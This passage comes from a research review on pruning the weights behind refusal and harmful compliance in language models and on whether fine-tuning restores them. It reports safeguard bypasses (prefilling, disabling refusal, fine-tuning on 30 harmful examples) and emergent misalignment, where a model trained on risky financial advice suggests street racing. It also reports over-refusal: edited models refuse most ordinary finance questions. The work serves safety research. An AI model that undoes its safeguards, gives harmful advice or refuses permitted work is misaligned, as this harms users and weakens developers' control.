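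| Quality of explanations (1 to 5), refusal bypassed | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Deleting the weights also partly damaged the models' understanding of harm. Llama now called almost a third of harmless requests harmful, and the scores for Qwen's explanations fell by more than a quarter, measured from the lowest possible score. These losses are still much smaller than the fall in harmful answers, so writing harmful content and recognising it must depend at least partly on different weights.

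Orgad and colleagues found that deleting the weights behind harmful compliance left the models able to refuse, and deleting those behind refusal left them able to comply. This pattern is called a double dissociation. Neurologists use it to argue that two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, for example when one patient with a brain injury can understand speech but not produce it, and another can produce it but not understand it. The models' sets of weights for different abilities also barely overlapped, with any two sets sharing at most 3.3% of the weights that were in either or both.

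Zhao and colleagues found a related separation between harmfulness and refusal in model activations. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction made them refuse without changing whether they classified the request as harmful. A model can therefore refuse a request that it does not classify as harmful, which the edited models appear to do when they refuse to explain a risk.

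Other pairs of abilities were harder to separate. Orgad and colleagues found no way to delete Llama's ability to detect harm without its trivia score and coherence collapsing too. They could make Qwen2.5-14B stop recognising harmful requests while its trivia score fell by only three points, but its average on the six reasoning and language tests dropped from 0.66 to 0.51, a loss of more than half its lead over guessing. Two of the six tests ask what are effectively yes-or-no questions, so a new tendency to answer "no" may explain part of the drop.

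Deleting the weights behind explanation had the opposite side effect, raising Qwen's harmfulness score with prefilling from 0.17 to 0.51. Orgad and colleagues suggest that some of these weights also contribute to refusal. Two abilities can depend on each other even when their most important weights are different.

### Over-refusal as a cost

Orgad and colleagues argue that an ideal safety system would understand harm without being able to cause it. Such a model could moderate content or help test other models. The edited models could not do this work unless someone first found a way around their refusals, because a moderator that refuses 91% of questions about whether something is harmful is of little use.

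A plausible reason for the extra refusals is that the probabilities of a model's possible next words must add up to one. If deleting the weights makes the opening of a compliant answer less probable, the other openings become more probable as a group, and in a model with safety training the most likely alternative is often a refusal.

The deletion also affected how the models answered harmless questions. Orgad and colleagues tested them on ordinary questions about money, a topic close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as how to profit from insider trading. Llama refused 2% of these questions before the deletion and 70% afterwards, and the share that received a long answer fell from 86% to 12%. The Qwen models rarely refused outright, but the smaller one now apologised in 73% of its replies and the larger one in 46%, usually before answering anyway.

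The trivia scores don't reflect this damage, which should count when judging whether the edit is worthwhile. The edited Llama model lost only four points on trivia, but it is much worse than the original for someone who wants financial information. Orgad and colleagues examined no neighbouring topic other than money in this way. Answers about medicines, computer security or chemistry might suffer similar damage.

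A developer could presumably fix the over-refusal by deleting refusal as well. The only remaining safeguard would then be the deletion of the weights behind harmful compliance, and in that condition the three models scored between 0.13 and 0.46 on new harmful requests.

### Where the separability comes from

Harmful compliance is easier to remove from some models than from others. Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce each model's harmfulness score without lowering its trivia score by more than five points. With prefilling, they reduced the harmfulness score by 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but only 48% in the pretrained version. Safety training seems to make the weights behind harmful answers easier to separate from the rest.

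Two pretrained Qwen models were an exception, since deletion removed 93% of their harmfulness. Both already refused or gave warnings in at least 40% of cases, so their pretraining text probably included examples of refusal. Orgad and colleagues did not repeat the test on these two models with refusal disabled, so the result may be due more to an increased tendency to refuse than to a lost ability to produce harmful content.

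Mistral-7B-Instruct's developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. Deletion removed 66% of its harmfulness with prefilling alone, but only 12% when Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal. Under the same conditions, deletion removed 82% of the harmfulness of the chat version of Llama. In Mistral, the deletion had mostly strengthened refusal and had done little to the model's underlying ability to produce harmful responses. The two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about safety training.

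The public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B allow a closer comparison. The table shows how much deleting weights could reduce each version's harmfulness without losing more than a given number of trivia points.

| Version of OLMo-3-7B | Prefilling only, 5-point limit | Refusal also disabled, 5-point limit | Refusal also disabled, 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial pretraining | 37% | not tested | not tested |
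| After further pretraining | 46% | not tested | not tested |
| After training on long texts | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% | 39% |
| After preference training | 98% | 83% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model refuses harmful requests, and deleting the weights behind harmful compliance does little except make it refuse more. After preference training, deleting them also impairs the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first adds refusal, and that further training then makes this ability separable by concentrating the components it depends on into a small set of weights.

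The second step is less certain than the table suggests. Orgad and colleagues also calculated the results with the loss in trivia score limited to 10% of each model's original score, which is about 4.4 points for OLMo. Under that limit and with refusal disabled, deletion removed 29% of the harmfulness after supervised fine-tuning, 37% after preference training and 29% after reinforcement learning. Tightening the limit by about half a point therefore almost eliminates the difference between the stages, which is large only if a developer can accept losing five points or more from a starting score of about 44%.

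Even if the difference is real, preference training may not have caused it. Preference training came after supervised fine-tuning, so the later versions had also had more training overall. Orgad and colleagues say that settling this would take a controlled experiment. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* gives another reason for caution, as it found that the representations of different kinds of harm changed together during training. This suggests that much of the change came from broad shifts in the model rather than from learning about particular harms.

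Model size also affected how well Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful compliance from general ability. They could not do so in the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model they tested, which has 1.5 billion weights. They succeeded in the 7-billion model, but with a significant loss of general ability, and most easily in the 14-billion and 32-billion models. If this trend continues, deletion would work better in the largest open models, but the experiments stop at 32 billion weights. The 32-billion model also retained more harmful ability on new requests than the smaller models did, so a good trade-off on familiar requests does not guarantee a thorough removal.

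### What deletion can prove

As with refusal, deletion is evidence that the model needs certain weights, but it needs them only partly for harmful compliance. The edited Llama model kept about half of its harmfulness score in the strongest test, so it can produce some harmful content without the deleted weights.

The full set of weights behind a model's harmful answers must be much larger than the 0.001% that someone can delete without too much damage to its other abilities. The next group of weights in the ranking also contributed to harmful answers, and the method is designed to keep any weight that ordinary tasks need. A weight that helps a model explain chemistry in general will stay in place even if dangerous answers about chemistry depend on it.

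The deleted weights are also spread widely through the model. Orgad and colleagues tried deleting only the weights within a run of consecutive layers. Five to seven layers had been enough for refusal, but for harmful compliance in Llama, they needed 16 of the 32 layers to match the full deletion. The best eight-layer run they tested left the harmfulness score at 0.61, close to the unedited model's 0.67. In the Qwen models, even the best run covering half of the layers fell well short. With Qwen2.5-14B, it left a score of 0.36, compared with 0.13 after the full deletion.

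This spread makes it unlikely that the deletion cuts a single link between accepting a request and writing the answer, but what the weights do is still unclear. Some may hold part of the skill of writing harmful content, while others may only help the model use knowledge stored elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues favour the view that the knowledge remains after the deletion, partly because fine-tuning on harmful examples restores some of the ability.

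## Why a deleted behaviour should be recoverable by anyone with the weights

Neither the deletion of refusal nor the deletion of harmful compliance should be permanent once other people have the weights. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can change all of them, including the zeros.
2. Deletion leaves most of the model's knowledge and machinery in place.
3. Further training can regrow the deleted weights or adapt other weights to do the same job.
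4. This training costs far less than teaching the ability to a new model.

If all four are true, deletion delays recovery but does not prevent it. How long the delay lasts is a question for experiments.

### Nothing keeps the zeros at zero

Engineers who want pruned weights to stay at zero during later training have to enforce this. Han, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *DSD*, trained image and speech networks with and without such enforcement. In GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network with 13 million weights, they deleted the smallest 30% of the weights in every layer but the first and continued training. After each update they multiplied the weights by a mask, a table of ones and zeros that reset the deleted weights to zero. Then they removed the mask and trained all the weights. The deleted weights moved away from zero in both directions.

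Han and colleagues wanted the weights to regrow because this made the network more accurate. Its error rate fell from 31.1% to 30.6% with the mask, and to 30.0% after they removed it. Someone who downloads a pruned language model and fine-tunes it with ordinary software also trains without a mask. But the experiment shows only that weights set to zero can change again. Han and colleagues had deleted the weights that mattered least, so the network had lost no behaviour that could return.

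Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models are versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to assess the range of modified versions that others could make, as well as the model they release. It adds that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of possible changes, including fine-tuning, editing and further pruning.

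A developer might avoid the problem by releasing a model that people can run but not change. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) suggests distributing models this way. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions Deep-Lock, a method that might encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify it, but describes such work as early-stage and technically demanding. If such a lock worked, the first premise would be false for that model, and the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense because users could not adapt it to their own purposes.

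### Most of the model is still there

Orgad and colleagues deleted at most one weight in 100,000, and their edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the harm. But the number of weights left is weak evidence by itself that the deleted behaviour can be recovered. Yu and colleagues found individual weights whose removal cripples an entire model, and the weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted were far from a random sample.

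*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can lose a behaviour and keep what supports it. Luo and colleagues pretrained small transformers on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text generated with half of the rules removed. The models soon stopped using the removed rules in their own text. But when given text that used those rules, they still interpreted it correctly and predicted what came next almost as well as possible. They lost this understanding only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

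Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to two kinds of change in the weights. Fine-tuning pushes steadily against the removed rules, so after t steps with learning rate η (the size of each step), a weight moves a distance proportional to ηt. The damage to understanding comes from random variation between batches of training text. Random steps partly cancel out, so the distance grows only in proportion to η√t. At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour should therefore take ten times as many steps to disappear, and the understanding should take a hundred times as many. Their measurements at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

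The same order of events occurred in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal representation of French began to decay only after about a hundred steps. In two real models for writing code, this gap appeared only in some cases.

These experiments concern fine-tuning, and deletion might do more damage to a model's understanding because it removes important weights. But deletion happens once and leaves all other weights unchanged, so they don't slowly drift.

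The drift is also the best reason to doubt the second premise, because the underlying knowledge may decay too if a developer trains for long enough. Luo and colleagues sped up this decay with a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and delayed or prevented it by pulling the weights back towards their original values. A developer who uses the second method to protect a model's useful abilities may therefore also preserve the knowledge behind the unwanted behaviour.

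### How training reaches a deleted weight

In a layer that computes yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ, training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of two factors:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) × xⱼ

The first factor is the error signal, which measures how the loss would change if output i were slightly larger. The second is the input to the weight. The weight itself is not a factor, so the gradient does not vanish when the weight is zero. One training step with learning rate η moves a deleted weight from zero to

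−η × (∂L/∂yᵢ) × xⱼ

With an error signal of −0.5, an input of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves from zero to 0.01. It stays at zero only if the input or the error signal is zero in every training example, or if their products happen to sum to zero.

Orgad and colleagues deleted weights with negative scores on harmful answers, which means that each weight had the opposite sign to its gradient. Training moves a weight against its gradient, so training on the same answers should push a deleted weight back towards its original sign if the gradient's sign has not changed. For example, a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of −0.05 would start to rise from zero. Deleting thousands of weights together changes the gradients, so this may not hold for every weight.

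Some training methods rely on zero weights having gradients. *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (2023) describes methods that keep most of a network's weights at zero and regularly bring some back into use. One group of these methods picks the zero weights with the largest gradients.

Rounding does not protect the zeros either. Developers usually store a released model at lower precision than they use in training, and Proud and Fram show that a change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size can disappear when the software rounds it. A deleted weight is zero, so this limit is also zero and even a very small update survives.

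### When a whole neuron is gone

Deleting every weight into and out of a neuron has a different effect. Take a neuron with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, which contributes v·f(ux) to the next layer. Here f is the neuron's activation function, which transforms its input. If δ is the error signal for the output that the neuron feeds, the gradients are

∂L/∂u = δ × v × f′(ux) × x

∂L/∂v = δ × f(ux)

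*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) uses these relations to add neurons to a network during training. It sets a new neuron's incoming weights, u, to zero, so that the neuron does not change the network's output, and gives it non-zero outgoing weights, v. If the activation function has f(0) = 0 and a non-zero slope at zero, the gradient for v is zero but the gradient for u is not. The incoming weights therefore start to grow, and the neuron begins to affect the output.

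If u and v are both zero, both gradients are zero too. Pochinkov and Schoots left neurons in this state when they deleted them to remove coding ability. Training cannot restore such a neuron unless someone first gives it new starting values, so other neurons have to take over its function.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. The model has two weights, a and b, and computes f = abX, where X is either +1 or −1. The behaviour to recover is returning X, which requires ab = 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its gradients are (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b.

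If a removal leaves the weights at (a, b) = (0, 1), the output is always zero, so the behaviour is gone. The gradient is −1 for a and zero for b, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to (1, 1) and restores the behaviour completely. If the removal leaves the weights at (0, 0), the output is also always zero, but both gradients are zero, so training never changes the weights.

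The second state is a fragile defence, although it looks perfect. If someone changes both weights to 0.01, seven steps at the same learning rate bring each to about 0.98 and the output to about 0.96X. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) explains that fine-tuning halts in the same way if both halves of a common type of model add-on start at zero. Designers usually avoid this by starting one half at zero and the other at random values.

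### Going around the deleted weights

Training can bring back a deleted behaviour without restoring the deleted weights if other weights can produce it. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important to refusal, fine-tuning still weakened refusal by changing the rest of the model.

Fine-tuning can undo a removal by accident. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) used a small network in which researchers could see how the weights represented individual logical rules. After they erased one rule, training on unrelated rules could bring it back. During that training, the weights moved almost exactly along the line they had followed during the erasure, which random drift does not explain well. The network was tiny and the erasure was a form of training, so it is uncertain whether the same would happen in a large model after pruning.

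This shows that training can start to move a model back towards the lost behaviour, but not that it will get there. The model might fit the training examples without regaining the general skill. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on harmful examples, the models sometimes gave answers that had the form of harmful content but no usable substance.

### How small an update could be enough

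Deleting 0.0005% of eight billion weights sets about 40,000 numbers to zero. For comparison, low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It keeps each original matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant. In the smallest version, rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, A and B each contain 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. With two such matrices in each of 32 layers, the total is 64 × 8,192, or about 524,000 numbers, which is 13 times as many as the deletion removed. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a total of about three million for a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B.

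An adapter of this kind changes nearly every entry in a matrix, including the deleted ones, but it cannot set each entry separately. If it restored a behaviour, it would probably do so through a new combination of changes rather than by rebuilding the original weights.

Much smaller updates can have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, which raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights from 76% to 91% on school maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The gain may be smaller than it appears, because the paper also lists a score of 88%, taken from earlier research, for the model before this training. The model could already do most of the maths,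 so the 13 numbers mainly helped it use an ability it had.

A pruned model may be in a similar position if its knowledge is intact. But these figures show only that there is enough room to compensate for the deleted weights, not that suitable values exist or that training would find them.

### The cost compared with starting again

Training on a token takes about as much computation in full fine-tuning as in pretraining the same model, so fine-tuning on a million tokens takes roughly a millionth of the computation of pretraining on a trillion. The fourth premise holds as long as recovery takes only a modest number of examples, which is probably the case if the model retains most of what it learned in pretraining.

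Luo and colleagues' bilingual model fits this expectation. When they put French back into the training text soon after the model had stopped writing it, the model recovered the language immediately. Once its representation of French had decayed, relearning was much harder. Recovery with little training therefore depends on the second premise, that the knowledge survives the removal.

The difficulty of recovering a behaviour may also depend less on computation than on whether the model still has the relevant knowledge. If it does, a few examples may be enough to make the model use that knowledge again. If the knowledge is gone, someone has to supply it, which could be difficult for a dangerous technical subject because few people can write correct examples or check them. Deleting the knowledge itself could therefore make recovery difficult even if the training took little computation.

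Nobody needs to recover a deleted behaviour if the intact weights are already public, as they were for the Llama and Qwen models that Orgad and colleagues pruned. Deletion can therefore protect a model only if the developer does it before the first release.

Keeping the original model private may not prevent recovery either. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the positions of the zeros in pruned image generators reveal something about what the pruning removed, and that some removed concepts partly return without retraining.

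### Whether removing the information would help

Recovery is easy when the knowledge survives. One argument is that developers should therefore remove the information itself, because a model with nothing left to recover should take a long time to relearn the behaviour. Rosati and colleagues tested this reasoning mathematically, using mutual information as their measure.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Y is the correct answer and Z is the model's output or internal representation, then

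I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The mutual information between Y and Z is H(Y) − H(Y | Z), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Suppose Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which is one bit of uncertainty. If Z always equals Y, the mutual information is one bit. If Z is always zero, the mutual information is zero, and no method of predicting Y from Z can do better than guessing. Zero mutual information is a much stricter condition than a model failing a test.

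Rosati and colleagues construct a model that meets this condition and still recovers in one step. It has a single weight a and computes Z = aX, where X is again +1 or −1 and the correct answer is Y = X. At a = 0 the output is always zero, so I(Y; Z) = 0. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives a = 1, which makes the output correct for both values of X.

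Recovery is fast because the input already contains everything needed for the answer, and the model only has to learn to pass it on. The model can learn this quickly for the same reason it can relearn a deleted weight, which is that the gradient depends on the error signal and the input. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general version for any layer that computes a weighted sum of fixed features. Setting all the layer's weights to zero removes every trace of the answer from its output, but leaves the output exactly as sensitive to changes in the weights as before.

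The theorem follows from the one-weight example. The model in that example has zero mutual information and recovers in one training step, so zero mutual information cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one step. The same holds if the mutual information is between the weights and a set of harmful training examples, because a model that has never seen those examples can also start at a = 0.

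The example removes information in only a narrow sense, which limits what it shows about real models. In a real network, the output of one layer might reveal nothing about knowledge that earlier layers still hold. A model that never saw a particular harmful dataset may also have learned similar things from other text. A developer who reports zero mutual information at one point in a model has therefore not shown that the knowledge is gone.

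The order of training examples can also change how long a behaviour takes to recover without changing how much information the weights hold about it. Rosati and colleagues consider a one-weight model trained on one harmful example, whose answer is +1 or −1, and several harmless examples that pull the weight towards zero. With five examples in total and a learning rate of 0.5, the weight ends at 0.5 times the harmful answer if that example came last, and at 0.03 times the answer if it came first. In both cases the sign of the weight gives the answer exactly, so the information is the same. But the model trained on the harmful example first starts further from the behaviour and takes longer to relearn it.

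### Identical outputs, different speeds

Two models can also give identical outputs but relearn at different speeds. In the model f = abX, the output is zero when a = 0, for any value of b. After one small training step with learning rate η, a becomes ηb and the output becomes ηb²X. A model with b = 1 therefore recovers 100 times as much in the first step as one with b = 0.1.

Rosati and colleagues built a similar structure on top of Pythia-160M, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. They added layers for sorting news articles into four topics and set one matrix to zero, so that the output contained no information about the topic. They then varied the scale of the matrix before it. At full scale, most training runs reached 70% accuracy after a single step. At one fiftieth of that scale, the runs took about 306 steps, and at smaller scales they did not reach 70% within 500.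 Reducing the scale would not prevent recovery, because a suitably higher learning rate would exactly reproduce the fast run.

Rosati and colleagues also tested an ordinary unlearning method on BERT-Tiny, a Google language model with only two transformer blocks. They taught it to sort news into four topics, then trained it to stop distinguishing world news from business news. Its accuracy on those two topics fell from 92% to about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then rescaled some of its weights without changing its outputs or internal representations. The model needed 280 training steps to relearn the distinction before the rescaling and 25 afterwards.

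The comparison comes from a single run, in which the removal was done by training rather than by deleting weights. In a separate test, six versions of a language model with 14 million weights gave the same outputs at the start but took between 865 and 1,825 steps to learn the same 128 random associations. Rosati and colleagues report a related effect in larger models trained on filtered data. The difference in speed is therefore not limited to BERT-Tiny, though the size of the difference varies widely.

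Other versions of BERT-Tiny help to explain what the removal had done:

| Version of BERT-Tiny | Steps to learn or relearn the distinction |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, never taught the news topics | about 75 |
| Taught the topics, then the distinction removed | about 252 |
| Random weights, no pretraining | more than 1,000 |

Pretraining made learning much faster even for a model that had never seen the task. General language ability may therefore be enough to explain fast relearning, so the speed does not prove that the removed knowledge was still in the weights.

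The removal also seems to have slowed learning, as the model that had lost the distinction took over three times as long to learn it as the model that had never learned it. But the comparison is uneven, because the first model scored 96% on the other two topics and the second scored 34%. The rescaling also removed the delay entirely in the one run where Rosati and colleagues tried it.

### What the theorem does not say

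Removing information could still slow an attacker, and Rosati and colleagues do not claim that it is useless. It can leave a model further from the unwanted behaviour, take away features that relearning would use, or make each training step less effective. Zero mutual information also remains a guarantee against someone who only reads the representation it covers and does no training.

The theorem is about guarantees. Information can be zero both in a model that recovers in one step and in one that stays stuck, as f = abX does at (0, 0), so a developer cannot tell which kind of model they have by measuring information alone. Slow recovery in one test does not guarantee slow recovery in general, because an attacker may be able to rescale the weights with little effort and start from a version of the same model that recovers faster.

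To guarantee that a deleted behaviour stays deleted, a developer would need an upper limit on how much progress each training step can make, for every attack the guarantee covers. Rosati and colleagues instead prove a lower limit. Under certain conditions on the gradients, the remaining loss shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. If that fraction is 10%, the loss falls to a hundredth of its starting value within 44 steps. The result gives the longest that recovery can take under those conditions, but the developer needs to know the shortest.

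## Experiments that retrain a model after deletion

Few researchers have deleted the weights behind a behaviour and then retrained the model to see whether the behaviour returns. In the existing experiments, much of the deleted behaviour returned. Small models that had lost half of their neurons could recognise names again after retraining. Retraining on 30 harmful examples restored much of the harmful compliance that Orgad and colleagues had deleted from larger models, but many of those models' answers still lacked usable content. It is also hard to tell whether a retrained model has recovered an old ability or learned it afresh.

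### Deleting half of a model's neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied three small models: DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and a 12-layer version of GPT-2. They first fine-tuned each model to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, a task called named entity recognition. They then ranked the model's neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the whole task.

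They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the real names that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After the deletion, DistilBERT had a precision of 0.019 and a recall of 0.147, so its F1 was 0.034. A perfect model has an F1 of 1. The table shows averages over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

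| Model and deleted neurons | Before deletion | After deletion | After 2 epochs of retraining | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly all of its performance within two epochs of retraining after deletion. When Lo and colleagues deleted the neurons most responsive to people's names, its F1 score on those names fell from 0.965 to 0.020 but also recovered, reaching 0.947 after two epochs.

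Deleting half of the neurons is a much cruder edit than the ones that removed refusal or harmful compliance. DistilBERT lost the whole task, not just the ability to recognise place names. Place names make up about 30% of the names in the English test data, so a model that had lost only those would have kept an overall F1 of nearly 0.8.

The retraining was also extensive. Lo and colleagues had first taught the models the task in three epochs of about 15,000 sentences each, so two epochs of retraining repeated two thirds of that training. They did not train an undamaged DistilBERT that had never seen the task for the same two epochs, and such a model might have reached a similar score. The experiment therefore shows that a model can relearn a task without half of its neurons, but not that relearning takes less training than learning. DistilGPT2 ended above its starting score, perhaps because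 eight more epochs would have improved the undamaged model as well.

### Where the concept reappeared

After retraining, Lo and colleagues ranked the surviving neurons again to see which now responded to place names. In DistilBERT, which has six layers, the last layer's share of the most responsive neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while the fourth layer's share rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons in the last two layers still responded most strongly on average, so the concept had spread to earlier layers without leaving the later ones.

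The results for the other two models give less support for a shift to earlier layers. In GPT-2, the responsive neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across layers. The paper's figures for DistilGPT2 conflict, with 26% of the unedited model's most responsive neurons in the last layer in one comparison and 7% in another.

Lo and colleagues also asked whether the neurons that took over had already responded to something similar. For each neuron, they listed the five words that activated it most before the deletion and after the retraining. They compared the two lists using word vectors, which place words of similar meaning close together. One DistilBERT neuron had originally responded to "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Administrative". After two epochs of retraining it had taken on place names, responding to "Maltese", "Damascus" and "Venezuelan". After eight epochs "Bronze" and "Egyptian" had returned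 to its list beside "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so the neuron had kept part of its old role.

In DistilBERT, neurons that responded strongly to place names after retraining tended to be ones that responded to words of similar meaning before and after retraining. Lo and colleagues warn against firmly linking the two, since the similarity scores varied widely. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they had acquired the deleted concept. The results fit the expectation that training can compensate for deleted weights by using others, but they are weak evidence about which neurons will acquire the deleted concept.

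### What random deletion shows

As a control, Lo and colleagues deleted the same number of neurons at random, but only in DistilGPT2. Random deletion halved the model's F1, while deleting the place-name neurons reduced it by about a tenth. The ranking had evidently not identified the neurons most important for the task. One possible reason is that very few place-name neurons were in the earliest part of the model, which random deletion damaged as much as any other part.

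The model that lost random neurons had passed its original score after eight epochs of retraining. It gained 0.111 in the first two epochs, against 0.069 for the model that lost its place-name neurons. Lo and colleagues describe recovery after random deletion as slower and conclude that rapid recovery is particular to concept neurons, but the randomly damaged model had a larger drop to recover from. In this model, then, recovery did not depend on which neurons were missing. There is no random-deletion control for DistilBERT, whose score fell dramatically and then recovered.

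### Thirty harmful examples

Orgad and colleagues ran an experiment that bears more directly on safety. After deleting the weights behind harmful compliance from three models, they fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples and gave the unpruned versions the same training. They then tested both versions on a separate collection of harmful requests, with and without prefilling.

The pruned models regained much of what they had lost, as measured by Orgad and colleagues' usual harmfulness score. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the score was often misleading. Some answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful reply but nothing anyone could act on. For example, when asked to develop a tool that posts fake reviews of businesses, the unpruned Llama model listed features in detail and scored 0.95. The pruned one gave the tool a name and a one-sentence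 description, but still scored 0.81.

In another case, the prompt was a request for a poem praising the Holocaust. The unpruned model wrote one and scored 0.36, while the pruned model condemned the Holocaust and scored 0.47. These are selected examples from a single model, but they show that a harmless answer can score higher than a harmful one.

Orgad and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to a malicious person. They told it to ignore anything already in the prefilled words. The unpruned models had a median rating of 9 in all three cases. The pruned models' ratings were lower, with many more answers between 1 and 4.

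Part of the ability had returned. The model could not have learned the specific content of its useful answers from the training examples, because the examples were few and the test requests were new. That content must have come from knowledge that the deletion left in the weights. The useful answers are therefore better evidence of recovery than any result in the experiment on place names, where the retraining covered the whole task.

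### Lasting damage or too little retraining

The empty answers are harder to interpret. The deletion may have destroyed something a model needs to write detailed harmful content, in which case further training would never fully restore that ability. Alternatively, 30 examples may have been enough to restore the form of a harmful answer but not its substance, and more examples might restore both.

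The same 30 examples were enough to make the unpruned models give highly useful answers, so the examples could bring out an ability that was intact. This supports the idea that pruning did real damage, and that the pruned models were missing more than the willingness to answer.

But this does not mean the damage is lasting. Retraining an unpruned model only has to stop it from refusing, while retraining a pruned model also has to compensate for tens of thousands of missing weights, which could simply take longer.

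The choice of training settings could also have limited how far the pruned models recovered. Orgad and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest harmfulness score, but an answer can score high by merely looking harmful. Settings chosen for the usefulness of the answers might produce a fuller recovery from the same 30 examples. An incomplete recovery after one short course of training is therefore weak evidence that the loss is permanent.

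Retraining on increasing numbers of examples would help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would train pruned and unpruned copies on the same examples, increasing the number in steps from 30 to several thousand, and have a judge rate how useful their answers to new requests were at each step. If the pruned copy caught up, 30 examples were too few. If its ratings levelled off well below the unpruned copy's, the damage would be lasting, at least against that kind of training. Running the test on a harmless ability, such as writing Perl, would avoid producing a more dangerous model.

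### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want it to do something useful, such as answer questions about their products. This training can accidentally weaken refusal, and it might also undo a deletion. To test this, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then made harmful requests without a jailbreak. The table shows the harmfulness scores. The scores from before training come from the untranslated requests in their multilingual test.

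| Model | Unpruned, before training | Unpruned, after training | Pruned, before training | Pruned, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

The pruned models remained less harmful than the unpruned ones, by 88% in Llama but only 32% in the largest Qwen model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised harmfulness much less in the pruned Llama model than in the unpruned one. In Qwen2.5-32B, the score rose by 0.140 in the pruned model and 0.129 in the unpruned one, so Orgad and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning raised harmfulness much less in the pruned models does not hold for Qwen2.5-32B.

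These increases do not prove that any deleted ability came back. The pruned models could already produce some harmful content when refusal was bypassed, and the largest had scored 0.46 in the strongest test before this training. Ordinary fine-tuning may only have weakened refusal and exposed harmful abilities that the deletion had missed. Repeating the strongest test after fine-tuning would show whether the underlying ability had grown. Either way, the developer faces the same practical problem, because a user could weaken the safeguard without meaning to.

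### Deleting weights before harmful fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues also deleted weights before fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful answer tends to give harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. In one example, a Qwen model had been trained to give risky financial advice. When a user said they were bored, it suggested street racing on deserted roads.

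They worked with three collections of 6,000 examples each, covering bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. For each collection, the experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 of the examples.
2. Have this copy answer the questions from the other 1,000, and use its answers to score the weights.
3. Delete the selected weights from the original model, which has not had the harmful training.
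4. Fine-tune this pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

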